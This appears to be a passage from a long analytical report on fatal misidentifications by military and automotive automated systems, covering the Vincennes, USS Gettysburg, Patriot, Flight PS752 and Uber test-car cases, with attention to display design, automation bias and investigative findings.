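The altitude reports that reached Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. The coordinator then began reporting that it was descending. General George Crist, who headed the regional command, gave the reported rate as 1,000 feet per mile. If the airliner had descended at that rate from 11,000 feet at 15 miles, it would have been at 6,000 feet at 10 miles, but the tapes recorded it at 12,950 feet.

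The readouts in front of the coordinator and the air-defence adviser would both have shown the climb. The adviser passed the report to Rogers without checking it. He later said of the crew members who made the reports, "I had no reason to doubt them."

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to help explain the discrepancy. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what he already expects. The coordinator was sure that an F-14 was attacking, and an attacking aircraft would probably descend. This explanation is plausible but hard to disprove, because almost any mistake in the expected direction would fit it.

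Fogarty also offered a simpler possible explanation, that the coordinator called out only the range and listeners took it for height, or that he confused the two numbers himself. The figures fit this fairly well, since the aircraft's range fell from 15 to 14 to 13 nautical miles as it approached. Anyone who took those numbers for thousands of feet would have heard a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, the same rate that Crist gave. The coordinator also remembered the missiles leaving when the aircraft was "10,000 feet at 10" miles, which was the right range but about 3,000 feet too low.

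Several crew members remembered the airliner being at 7,800 feet at or near the moment of firing, and the ship included that altitude in its report that day. The airliner did pass through 7,800 feet, but as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit. The crew members had apparently seen a real altitude reading but remembered it as earlier than it was.

Three other crew members supported the coordinator's report that the aircraft was descending, though Crowe noted that they might not have reached that conclusion independently. They could hear one another on a shared voice circuit, so their agreement may be little stronger as evidence than a single report.

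*Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992) disputes the emphasis on stress. Dotterway's thesis, written at the Naval Postgraduate School, compares the tapes with the witnesses' recollections and sides with Rogers, who believed that the crew had confused two aircraft because of a change in track number. The Vincennes first shared the airliner's track as number 4474, but the number later changed to 4131. At about 06:52 an operator called up 4474 again and got data on another aircraft, which was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots.

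That is close to the 445 knots the ship reported, and much closer than the airliner's real speed, so Dotterway's explanation deserves some weight. It accounts less well for the reported height. The distant aircraft was at 11,900 feet, and the computer dropped track 4474 about 40 seconds after the operator called it up. By the inquiry's timings, this had happened by about 06:53:45, roughly when reports of a descent began to reach Rogers. Confusing the track numbers might explain some earlier recollections of a descent, but probably not the reports in the last half-minute.

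The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the false descent contributed to the decision to fire. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, since Rogers had many other reasons to fire and very little time. Crist thought the adviser's last report might have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

### Accurate data on a poor display

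The tapes support Fogarty's judgment that Aegis had performed excellently and Crowe's that it had collected accurate data. But a display can make even a correct number hard to use.

An analyst named Wills, comparing the Vincennes and the Gettysburg for the American Homefront Project (2025), said that what appears on the screen can be deceptive. This describes the typed "F-14" label better than the altitude, which the consoles showed correctly. But they showed only the current altitude, so to tell whether the aircraft was climbing, an operator had to remember an earlier figure and compare the two while reading several other numbers and listening to people shout.

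Captain Rogers was following the battle on the large screens, which could not display height in real time. Yet Fogarty called height one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent.

Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider displaying altitude on the large screens and look for a way to make the range gate follow the selected track. Crowe went further and asked for a display of whether a contact was "ascending" or "descending". The computer already had the data for this. It had recorded the airliner at 11,230 feet from 16 miles away and at 12,950 feet from 10 miles away, a climb of 1,720 feet.

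Crowe also wanted crucial information separated from the rest, so that the captain and his assistants did not have to keep looking from one display to another. These changes would have made a false report easier to catch, though Aegis still would not have identified the aircraft.

### The jets of 22 December 2024

USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. On the evening of 21 December 2024, the carrier's jets attacked Houthi targets in Yemen. The Houthis, an armed movement backed by Iran, responded sooner than the Americans expected. The group's ships and aircraft shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*.

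A few hours later, in the early morning of 22 December local time, the Gettysburg's crew mistook two returning F/A-18 Super Hornets for more cruise missiles. The first had been refuelling other jets and was approaching the carrier. Its two crew members saw a missile leave the cruiser and thought it was aimed at a drone, until it turned toward them. They ejected before it hit, and rescuers picked them up.

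The crew of the second jet saw the explosion, then another missile heading toward them. The pilot lit the afterburners and waited with a hand on the ejection handle. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. The Gettysburg also tracked a third friendly jet but did not fire on it.

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the fullest account of the investigation the Navy released in December 2025. The ship's IFF equipment had failed intermittently during the deployment. At times it displayed old replies, omitted replies in Mode 5 (a newer military mode), or failed to match replies with tracks from the network ships use to share radar data.

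The data link, Link 16, had also been failing for weeks. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* explains that each equipped aircraft uses it to send out its own position and identity automatically. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the link was down from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. that night. It had apparently been back for two hours when the cruiser fired at about 11:25 p.m., but the investigators still listed a fault in the link's position and identity reports among the ship's deficiencies.

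Other sources of information were also weak. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. A radar aircraft overhead, which could have provided a second view, was having trouble with its radar.

The crew had also lost track of who was flying. The early Houthi attack had led commanders to switch some of the strike jets to defending the ships, which surprised the cruiser's captain. As aircraft returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and the crew of the Gettysburg came to believe that all the friendly aircraft had landed, so they had few innocent explanations for anything still flying toward the carrier. They labelled the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly", and later misidentified them as missiles.

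### Faults that the crew could not see

Several watchstanders, the crew members on duty at the consoles, told investigators that the IFF often failed. But those on duty during the shootdown did not know it was failing then, and nobody had properly reported the faults up the chain of command. Intermittent faults are hard to allow for because even people who know about them have to guess whether the system is working at a given moment.

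A cruise missile never replies to an IFF query, and a friendly jet whose reply gets lost looks the same. Suppose ten friendly jets approach the ships for every missile, and working equipment loses 1% of the jets' replies. A missing reply then multiplies the odds of a missile by 100, which makes the probability about 91%. If a fault loses half the replies, a missing reply only doubles the odds and the probability is about 17%, but a crew that doesn't know about the fault will act as if it were 91%.

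A second system protects against this only if it is working. A contact that is silent on both IFF and Link 16 is very unlikely to be friendly if both systems are working, but if both are degraded, the two silences can seem to confirm each other even though neither is much evidence.

A glance at the right readout would have shown the Vincennes crew that the aircraft was not descending, and Crowe's "ascending" sign would have addressed this problem. On the Gettysburg, closer attention to the console might not have helped, because the console may have lacked the answers that would have identified the jets. That crew needed a display that distinguished "this aircraft did not answer" from "the equipment may not be receiving answers", or at least someone to tell them that answers might be missing.

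On the Vincennes, Rogers and his adviser relied on what colleagues told them and did not check the computer. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators of the 2024 shootdown faulted the Gettysburg's crew for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. Advice to trust the machine more would have helped the Vincennes crew that morning but would have been wrong for the Gettysburg's.

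Information from outside the ship could have made up for the faulty equipment. The carrier was recovering its own jets at the time, and people elsewhere in the group knew it. But the Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, and its crew had not helped plan the strike on Yemen. One official in the group told investigators that the ships never really had the chance to learn from training together.

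### The calls to stop

At about 11:25 p.m. a lawyer on the carrier group's staff noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown an enemy missile. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The Navy has a code word for suspected friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but nobody used it in time.

According to Air Force Times, the group's battle watch captain, the officer overseeing operations at the time, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that calls to cease fire were ignored or not heard, and that people were confused about what the Gettysburg was shooting at. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that the investigators also concluded that the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot.

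That would have required a very fast reaction, because the cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute. Most of the five-minute delay came too late to affect the second jet, but it could still have endangered the third, which the cruiser was also tracking. The Vincennes had no second chance, because it fired both its missiles at Flight 655 within moments, and nobody on board knew to call.

### What the Navy concluded and withheld

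The investigators found that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him. Task & Purpose and Breaking Defense quote them as calling it "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that he had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain a clear understanding of it, partly because of earlier decisions beyond his control.

They also faulted others across the group, concluding that these people had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but failed to challenge the mistake forcefully. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the total risk from the group's equipment and inexperience.

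The 1988 reviewers had used a more lenient test. Crowe asked whether Rogers had acted prudently given what he believed, including his mistaken belief that the aircraft was an F-14. Under the 2024 test, the correct altitude shown on the consoles would have counted as available information.

The Navy's public summary is narrower than the investigation. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the group. It does not mention the IFF or the data link, so a reader of the summary alone would think that only people had failed.

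Navy officials were more open about the equipment when they briefed reporters. They said that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, not just cruisers, that the Navy had spent over $55 million since the shootdown on correcting deficiencies in Aegis, and that it had started 15 training initiatives. Taylor (2026), in *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance*, reports that the Navy can now send software changes to ships at sea faster, though the main example is defence against drones. Such repairs remove known faults, but crews will still need a way to detect new ones as they occur.

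The public knows much less about who was held accountable for the shootdown. In the 152-page report it released, the Navy blacked out the names of those responsible, any punishments and many of the conclusions. The report also leaves out the name of the captain, Justin Hodges, who left the ship in January 2025. News reports say the Navy "relieved" him, a word it uses for both routine changes of command and dismissals.

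A senior officer said the Navy had taken action "across all the operators involved" and added, "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world." Kirk Lippold, who commanded USS Cole when al-Qaida attacked it in 2000, told Task & Purpose that the public and lawmakers need to see the investigations and know who was held accountable.

The Pentagon also removed most names from the 1988 report, but left in Rogers's name and the outcome. Fogarty recommended no discipline for anyone, but Crist sent the air-defence adviser a letter of censure for failing to make sure his information was accurate. Crowe recommended withdrawing the letter, and the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, agreed.

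In 2024, some of the complaints about secrecy came from inside the Navy. The lost jet's pilot described the ejection to squadron mates, and somebody posted the account on social media. The investigators attributed such leaks to aircrew being upset that nobody seemed to be fixing the problem or answering for it.

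## Two mistaken shootdowns by missile batteries on land

People decide what a radar track is on an Aegis ship, whereas the computer on a Patriot battery, part of the US Army's main missile-defence system, sorts each track into a category before the crew decides whether to act on it. In March 2003 a Patriot crew in Kuwait accepted a wrong category from the computer and killed two British airmen. In January 2020 the operator of an Iranian missile launcher near Tehran relied on a radar that had lost its alignment with north and shot down an airliner with 176 people aboard.

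### A jet that fitted the definition of a missile

At 23:48 UTC on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, two Royal Air Force Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile appeared on its screen, heading straight for the battery. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar signals, so the crew had reason to think it was under attack. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. The crew fired in self-defence and hit the second Tornado at 17,938 feet, just after the pilot began to descend. Both airmen died instantly, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the RAF inquiry.

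The Patriot computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the features it used. The computer's category "anti-radiation missile" was defined by limits on such features, which were very broad because the US Army had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. A fast jet descending toward the battery without a working IFF set fell within those limits.

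The investigators thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Widening a category to include another type of missile prevents missed detections only if the enemy has that type, so any limits the Army had widened to cover missiles Iraq did not own could only add false alarms in Kuwait.

McCarthy (2013), in the MIT thesis *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, thinks the definition of an anti-radiation missile was probably broad because the Army uses Patriot all over the world and the system has to recognize missiles that fly in very different ways. A narrow definition also depends on good intelligence, because a battery might not recognize a missile that nobody knew Iraq had. But the Tornado was the only target that American Patriot crews engaged as an anti-radiation missile during the invasion.

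Anyone with access to the rule's criteria could have checked which ones a track met. A faithful explanation of the label would have been that the track was descending toward the battery, its speed and height were within the limits, and it did not answer IFF. All of this was true of the Tornado, but it would have shown only that the track met the criteria, which gave the crew no reason to hold fire. To judge whether the criteria were suitable for use over Kuwait, someone had to know which missiles Iraq had and how friendly jets came in to land.

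Because the rule was readable, investigators could later identify exactly what was wrong with it. This supports readable rules as a remedy for opaque models, but someone could have done the same check before the war.

### Why nobody corrected the label

Coalition aircraft in Iraq used two IFF modes, the encrypted Mode 4 and the unencrypted Mode 1. Ground crew checked the Tornado's Mode 4 before the engines started and found it working. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft also reported no fault. Yet the inquiry found no firm evidence that the jet had answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a type of power failure that might not trigger a cockpit warning. The RAF had a procedure for returning without IFF, but the airmen could use it only if they knew their IFF had failed.

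The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1. The Ministry of Defence lists the missing codes as a contributory factor. Loading them may have made little difference, because if the power failure disabled the Tornado's whole IFF set, the jet would not have answered in Mode 1 either.

The missing communications equipment was probably more important. It was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider picture of who was flying where. As McCarthy notes, this left the crew with one source of identification, Mode 4, which failed. According to The Cove, the other Tornado's IFF was working, and the crew would have been more likely to overrule the computer if it had known that the two jets were flying as a pair and following the published procedures.

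Waiting might also have saved the Tornado. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had held its fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the jet's flight path changed. A jet on its way to land will level off or turn, while a missile aimed at a radar keeps coming at it. But the crew could not have known this would happen, and waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real.

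Sources disagree about how long the crew had. The inquiry gives about a minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army study, gives less than ten seconds. The Cove reports three minutes between the computer's classification and the destruction of the jet, which would include the Patriot missile's flight. The three figures may measure different intervals. With a minute, a crew can watch the track a little longer and perhaps call the neighbouring battery, but in ten seconds it can do little except accept or reject the classification.

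The crew complied with its rules of engagement, but the inquiry criticized those rules as not robust enough to stop a crew from firing on a misclassified friendly aircraft. It also found that the planners of the return routes had not taken the batteries' positions into account. The head of RAF Strike Command also recommended that every aircraft exchange a test IFF query and reply with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning come on for every type of IFF failure.

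### Trained to trust the system

In April 2003 a Patriot crew shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the computer had classified the jet as a ballistic missile. An overly broad definition is a less obvious explanation, since a ballistic missile usually comes down much faster than a jet can fly. Hawley gives few details of the incident, but he lists dropped and wrongly matched tracks among the conditions that led to mistaken engagements during the war. If that happened here, the computer may have applied a reasonable definition to a track that did not correspond to any single object.

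Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, had asked the Army Research Laboratory, where Hawley worked, to find out how the Army had got into a position where such accidents could happen. Vane was worried about what he called the crews' "absolute trust in automation". American Patriot units had engaged targets 11 times during the invasion, nine times against ballistic missiles and twice against friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were mistakes.

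Mistaken shootdowns were rare relative to the number of flights. McCarthy summarizes a review by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, which counted more than 41,000 coalition sorties, or about one mistaken shootdown per 20,000. The error rate per aircraft tracked must be higher, since many flights never came near a battery, but it could still be very low. Mistakes made up a large share of engagements because real targets were so rare. With only nine real missiles, Patriot crews would have had to shoot down fewer than one friendly aircraft per 450,000 sorties to keep that share below 1%.

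With error rates like these, a lot depends on whether the crew catches the computer's mistakes:

chance of firing on a friendly aircraft = chance of a wrong label × chance that the crew accepts it

A crew that rejected nine in ten wrong labels would cut the number of friendly aircraft shot down by 90 percent. If the crew accepted every label, it would prevent none of these shootdowns, and the battery would in effect be fully automatic.

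The Army had trained its crews to accept the labels. Hawley describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question", and the British inquiry describes the training in almost the same words. Crews practised fixed routines, and the Army often put inexperienced people in the most important positions. Hawley calls the result automation bias.

The Army also had evidence that such trust was unwarranted. A series of operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Later software did not fully correct this, and the findings were not incorporated into the crews' training or procedures. Hawley reports that the Army assumed operators would make up for the errors but never tested whether they could. Evaluators often treated problems with human performance as training issues to address later, and most were never addressed.

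Patriot crews had reason to trust the system. They successfully engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. A crew that hesitated over every label might have let one through. The crews needed to know where the computer was weak, so that they could trust it with a ballistic missile falling from the north and be more careful with a lone track descending toward a friendly airfield. The test results could have helped the Army teach them this.

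"Automation bias" also describes the missile crew that shot down the Tornado less well than it describes the institution that trained them. The term implies that people had other evidence and failed to check it, but this crew had almost none. Hawley warns against putting too much blame on the operators, and traces the problem to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

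As a first remedy, the Army tested new software and a coordination centre that would let more people see the wider situation before anyone fired. Hawley compares the centre to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser, though the crew of the Vincennes had one and still misread its displays. The test results were mixed. Mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent", and Hawley thought the crews had not had enough training. The request to release the software mostly left out these problems.

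### A launcher that had lost north

In the early hours of 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in retaliation for the US killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Iran expected a counterattack, so it put its air defences on their highest alert and positioned mobile missile launchers around Tehran. At 06:12 local time, Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off from the city's Imam Khomeini airport. Less than three minutes later, a missile from one of these launchers exploded near the Boeing 737. The operator fired a second missile about 30 seconds after the first. The aircraft crashed, killing all 176 people aboard.

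The launcher was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own radars and missiles. A radar on a vehicle measures a target's direction relative to the vehicle. To get a compass direction, the system has to add the direction in which the vehicle itself is facing:

compass direction of target = heading of vehicle + direction relative to vehicle

If the system has the wrong heading, every compass direction is wrong by the same amount. The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) reports that someone misaligned the launcher with north after it had moved, causing a 107-degree error. Iran's final report in March 2021 changed the figure to 105 degrees. The table uses the 2020 angles.

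| | In reality | As the launcher showed it |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the airliner from the launcher | 143°, southeast | 250°, west-southwest |
| Direction in which the airliner was flying | 309°, northwest | 52°, northeast |
| Distance, speed and height | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Movement toward the launcher | Yes | Yes |

In the first row, 143 plus 107 is 250. In the second, 309 plus 107 is 416, which is 56 degrees after subtracting a full circle. Binnie points out in *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner* that the report's map shows 56 but its text gives 52. With either figure, an airliner leaving Tehran's airport appeared to be coming from the direction of Iraq and heading for Tehran.

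This is an error in the sensor's frame of reference, the fixed directions against which it reports its measurements. It is hard to notice on the screen because it turns the whole picture by the same angle, so the distances between aircraft, their speeds and the angles between their paths are still right. The launcher can still hit its target, because its own radar guides the missile and both use the same rotated directions. To find the error, the crew has to compare the picture with something outside it, such as the known position of the airport or another radar's bearing on the same aircraft.

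### Iran's four errors

Iranian officials denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft. The July 2020 report then described four errors, and stated that the launcher would not have targeted the airliner if any one of them had not occurred:

1. The launcher was out of alignment with north.
2. The operator reported the target to a coordination centre, but the message did not arrive.
3. He classified the target as a threat.
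4. He fired without permission, although the procedures prohibited firing if he could not reach the centre.

The operator fired about 45 seconds after detecting the aircraft. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, said the operator had ten seconds to decide, but by the report's times, about 20 seconds passed between the operator's message and the launch.

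The fourth rule was a sensible safeguard because it made the lack of a reply a reason to hold fire. By Iran's account, the Tor operator would not have shot down the airliner if he had followed his rules, whereas the Patriot crew followed its rules and still shot down a friendly jet.

The coordination centre also had the information he lacked, because it had cleared the flight to start its engines about 20 minutes earlier. Binnie notes that the centre might have recognized the alignment error if the message had got through.

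### Why misalignment is not enough

Canada lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents on the flight and set up its own forensic team. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) accepts that the launcher was probably misaligned and that the operator probably mistook the airliner for a hostile target. It finds no evidence that anyone had planned the attack, but concludes that the misalignment alone should not have led to the launch.

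Its first reason is that the misalignment affected only direction. The missile experts the team consulted said it should not have changed the operator's reading of the aircraft's speed or climb, and an airliner climbing after take-off moves differently from an incoming cruise missile.

Some made-up numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose the operator starts out thinking that one unknown track in ten is a missile. Suppose also that 90% of missiles would come from the direction of Iraq, and that only 1% of airliners would appear to. The false direction then raises the probability of a missile from 10% to 91%. But if 95% of airliners at this distance from the airport would be climbing steadily, and only 1% of missiles would, the climb lowers the probability to about 10% again, so reading it correctly could have cancelled out the effect of the false direction.

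That assumes the operator could read the height well enough to see the climb. Canada's team did not know how, or how precisely, this launcher displayed height. Its experts said such radar screens typically show an unidentified object only as an icon, and it was unclear whether the operator could judge the aircraft's size from the strength of the echo.

The transponder is also weaker evidence against the operator than it appears. It was working, and air traffic controllers were receiving its signals, but Russian IFF equipment may use a different radio band from civilian transponders. Canada could not establish whether the launcher had any IFF equipment, or whether it could have read the airliner's reply. The Tor also has a camera that might have picked up the aircraft's flashing lights, though it was still dark and the city's lights may have interfered.

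The false direction may also have affected the operator's attention. If his commanders had assigned him a sector facing Iraq, the misalignment would have placed the airliner inside it, and Canada's experts thought he might have fixed on the plane and neglected other clues. Hajizadeh said the air-defence network had warned all units of incoming cruise missiles several times that night. No American attack came, so these warnings were presumably false alarms too. Like the crew of the Vincennes, the operator was expecting an attack when an airliner appeared.

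The second reason is that nine other airliners had left the airport that day before Flight 752, four of them after 04:54, when Iran says the launcher moved 100 metres and lost its alignment. If the radar was on, those four would also have seemed to come from the southwest, and the operator and his commanders would have had several chances to notice that scheduled flights were appearing in the wrong place. The operator did not fire at any of them, so something besides the misalignment must have been different when Flight 752 took off.

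Iran responds that the launcher was on standby from when it moved until 06:07, five minutes before Flight 752 took off. If its radar was off, the crew would have had nothing to compare. The Government of Canada doubts this, because a launcher on the highest alert would normally be operating. It also doubts that such a short move would have misaligned the launcher, since these systems do not usually need realigning after one. Both arguments are based on normal practice, not on records from this launcher.

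It is also unclear why the message failed. Hajizadeh suggested jamming or an overloaded network. Canada found no evidence of jamming and thought overload was more likely. But an overloaded network should also have affected other launchers, and Iran has not said whether it did.

### What remains in Iran's hands

Canada's report also has limits. The government that commissioned it was seeking reparations from Iran, and the report relies partly on secret intelligence that outsiders cannot check. Canada's investigators could not examine the crash site, the witnesses or the launcher's recordings. Iran rejected the report, according to Rudaw's *Canada says Iran reckless in downing Ukrainian flight*.

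Iran's account has the least detail on the most important questions. Its civilian investigators treated the military's actions as outside the scope of their final report. They did not explain how the operator decided that the target was a threat, what the rest of his crew were doing, or whether anyone had given him the list of civilian flights. Canada had unconfirmed information that he may have been an instructor on the Tor. If so, inexperience would be a poor explanation for his mistake.

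The final report, as quoted by the Aviation Safety Network, attributes the shootdown to an "unanticipated error in threat identifications". The error seems foreseeable, because Iran had placed launchers on high alert near a working airport and knew from the loss of Flight 655 in 1988 that a military could mistake an airliner for a threat. Its military had rated the risk of making that mistake with a departing airliner as "low". Iran kept the airspace over Tehran open and gave airlines no warning. The only precaution that applied to Flight 752 was that the military had to approve each departure, which could protect the aircraft only if the launcher's operator received the approval.

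After the shootdown, the military repeated its risk assessment, this time including the errors that had led to the launch, and again concluded that the flight had been safe to operate. One disaster does not prove that a low estimate was wrong, but the military needed figures to show why adding four failures in a row left the estimate unchanged. Canada's team found little detail behind Iran's risk ratings.

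Iran's military prosecutor had indicted ten officials by 2021, but Iran did not say who they were or what they had done. That year Canada said it would negotiate with Iran over reparations and could turn to the International Court of Justice if the talks failed. In July 2023 Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom brought a case against Iran there.

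## The Uber test car collision of 2018

Each of the shootdowns required a person to decide to fire, whereas a self-driving car brakes and steers based on its own classifications, and the person inside has to act only when the car gets something wrong. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Hers was the first death involving an autonomous test vehicle.

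The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's recordings. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software classified Herzberg at intervals as short as a tenth of a second.

### A category that kept changing

The car, a modified Volvo XC90, had eight radars, a set of cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The software combined their readings and labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then calculated each object's likely path from the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history, and from a goal typical of its category. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would keep following that lane.

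Herzberg was walking from the car's left to its right. The car was in the right-hand lane, travelling at about 44 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path | In the car's path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | No |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary | No |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | No |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane | No |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | No |
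| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | No |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | No |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary | Partly |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Yes; the system recognizes an emergency |

Each time the software changed Herzberg's category, it treated her as a new object and discarded her tracking history. Without earlier positions to compare, it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a category lasted a little longer, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a car or cyclist would. Neither prediction put her in the car's path.

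The NTSB's measurements are enough to work out the crossing by hand. At 5.6 seconds before impact, Herzberg was about 10 feet from the median curb. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left lane, which by the road's dimensions began about 20 feet from the curb. She had covered 10 feet in 1.7 seconds, or about 5.9 feet per second, a brisk walk. If she kept going at that pace,

position at impact = 20 + 5.9 × 3.9 ≈ 43 feet

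The car's lane ran from about 33 to 47 feet, so a straight line through two of the pedestrian's positions would have predicted the collision almost four seconds ahead. The line puts her at 34 feet 1.5 seconds before impact, when the software registered an object partly in the car's lane. These positions are rounded, and real tracking software has to handle noisier ones, but she crossed steadily.

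At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of the object. This would have been a sensible way past something stationary, but Herzberg was walking to the right, and 0.3 seconds later the plan no longer worked.

The lost tracking history was probably only part of the problem. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the software kept classifying Herzberg as a bicycle, so it had about a second of history, during which she moved about six feet sideways. It still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The software seems to have given more weight to the goal it assumed for a bicycle than to her actual movement, although the NTSB notes that the prediction used factors beyond those listed in its report.

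### A pedestrian with no reason to cross

The software had a pedestrian category but never applied it to Herzberg. That label would have helped only partly, because Uber's designers had not included crossing outside a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. The software could have predicted her crossing from her movement, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

The recordings do not show why the system chose the labels it did. In one passage, the NTSB says the system never classified her as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk. But its description of the design links crosswalks only to path prediction, not to classification. The bicycle at her side may have affected the classification, which would at least explain the repeated "bicycle" labels.

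Jaywalkers were common where Uber's system operated, as wild oxen were at Melagiri. Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The median beside the crash site had what looked like a brick footpath, though signs directed pedestrians to use the crosswalk.

### Why the car waited a second

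The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held off braking for one second, a pause Uber called "action suppression". The pause applied whenever avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. During the pause, the software checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over.

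Uber's reason, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, was that the system was still in development and the company was concerned it would detect hazards that did not exist and make extreme manoeuvres to avoid them. This is the usual trade-off between false alarms and misses, and a false alarm on a busy road can injure people. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say whether sudden braking caused any of these.

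The system relied on the operator during the pause but did not alert her when it began. The alarm sounded only when the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact. Even then, the car did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only if that would prevent the collision within its braking limits. Otherwise, it was designed to sound the alarm and slow down gradually. The NTSB accepts that a brief pause may be reasonable on technical grounds, but it concludes that not braking hard when this could only soften an impact made testing on public roads more dangerous.

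Even without the pause, the car would have hit Herzberg at more than 30 mph instead of 39, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up. Full braking at the moment the pause began might just have stopped the car in time. It was then about 73 feet from the point of impact, based on its recorded speeds. It needed about 68 feet to stop from 43 mph, according to police measurements of the brakes and road surface.

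The Volvo also had an emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British car-testing organization, got similar results on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

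After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its category changed. It also let the software predict that pedestrians might cross outside a crosswalk, and removed the pause before braking. In Uber's simulation, the new software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so the result is weak evidence of how often the car would brake unnecessarily at 45 mph.

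### The operator's attention

Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, was alone in the car. Footage from a camera facing her showed that she looked down toward the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and she braked 0.7 seconds afterward.

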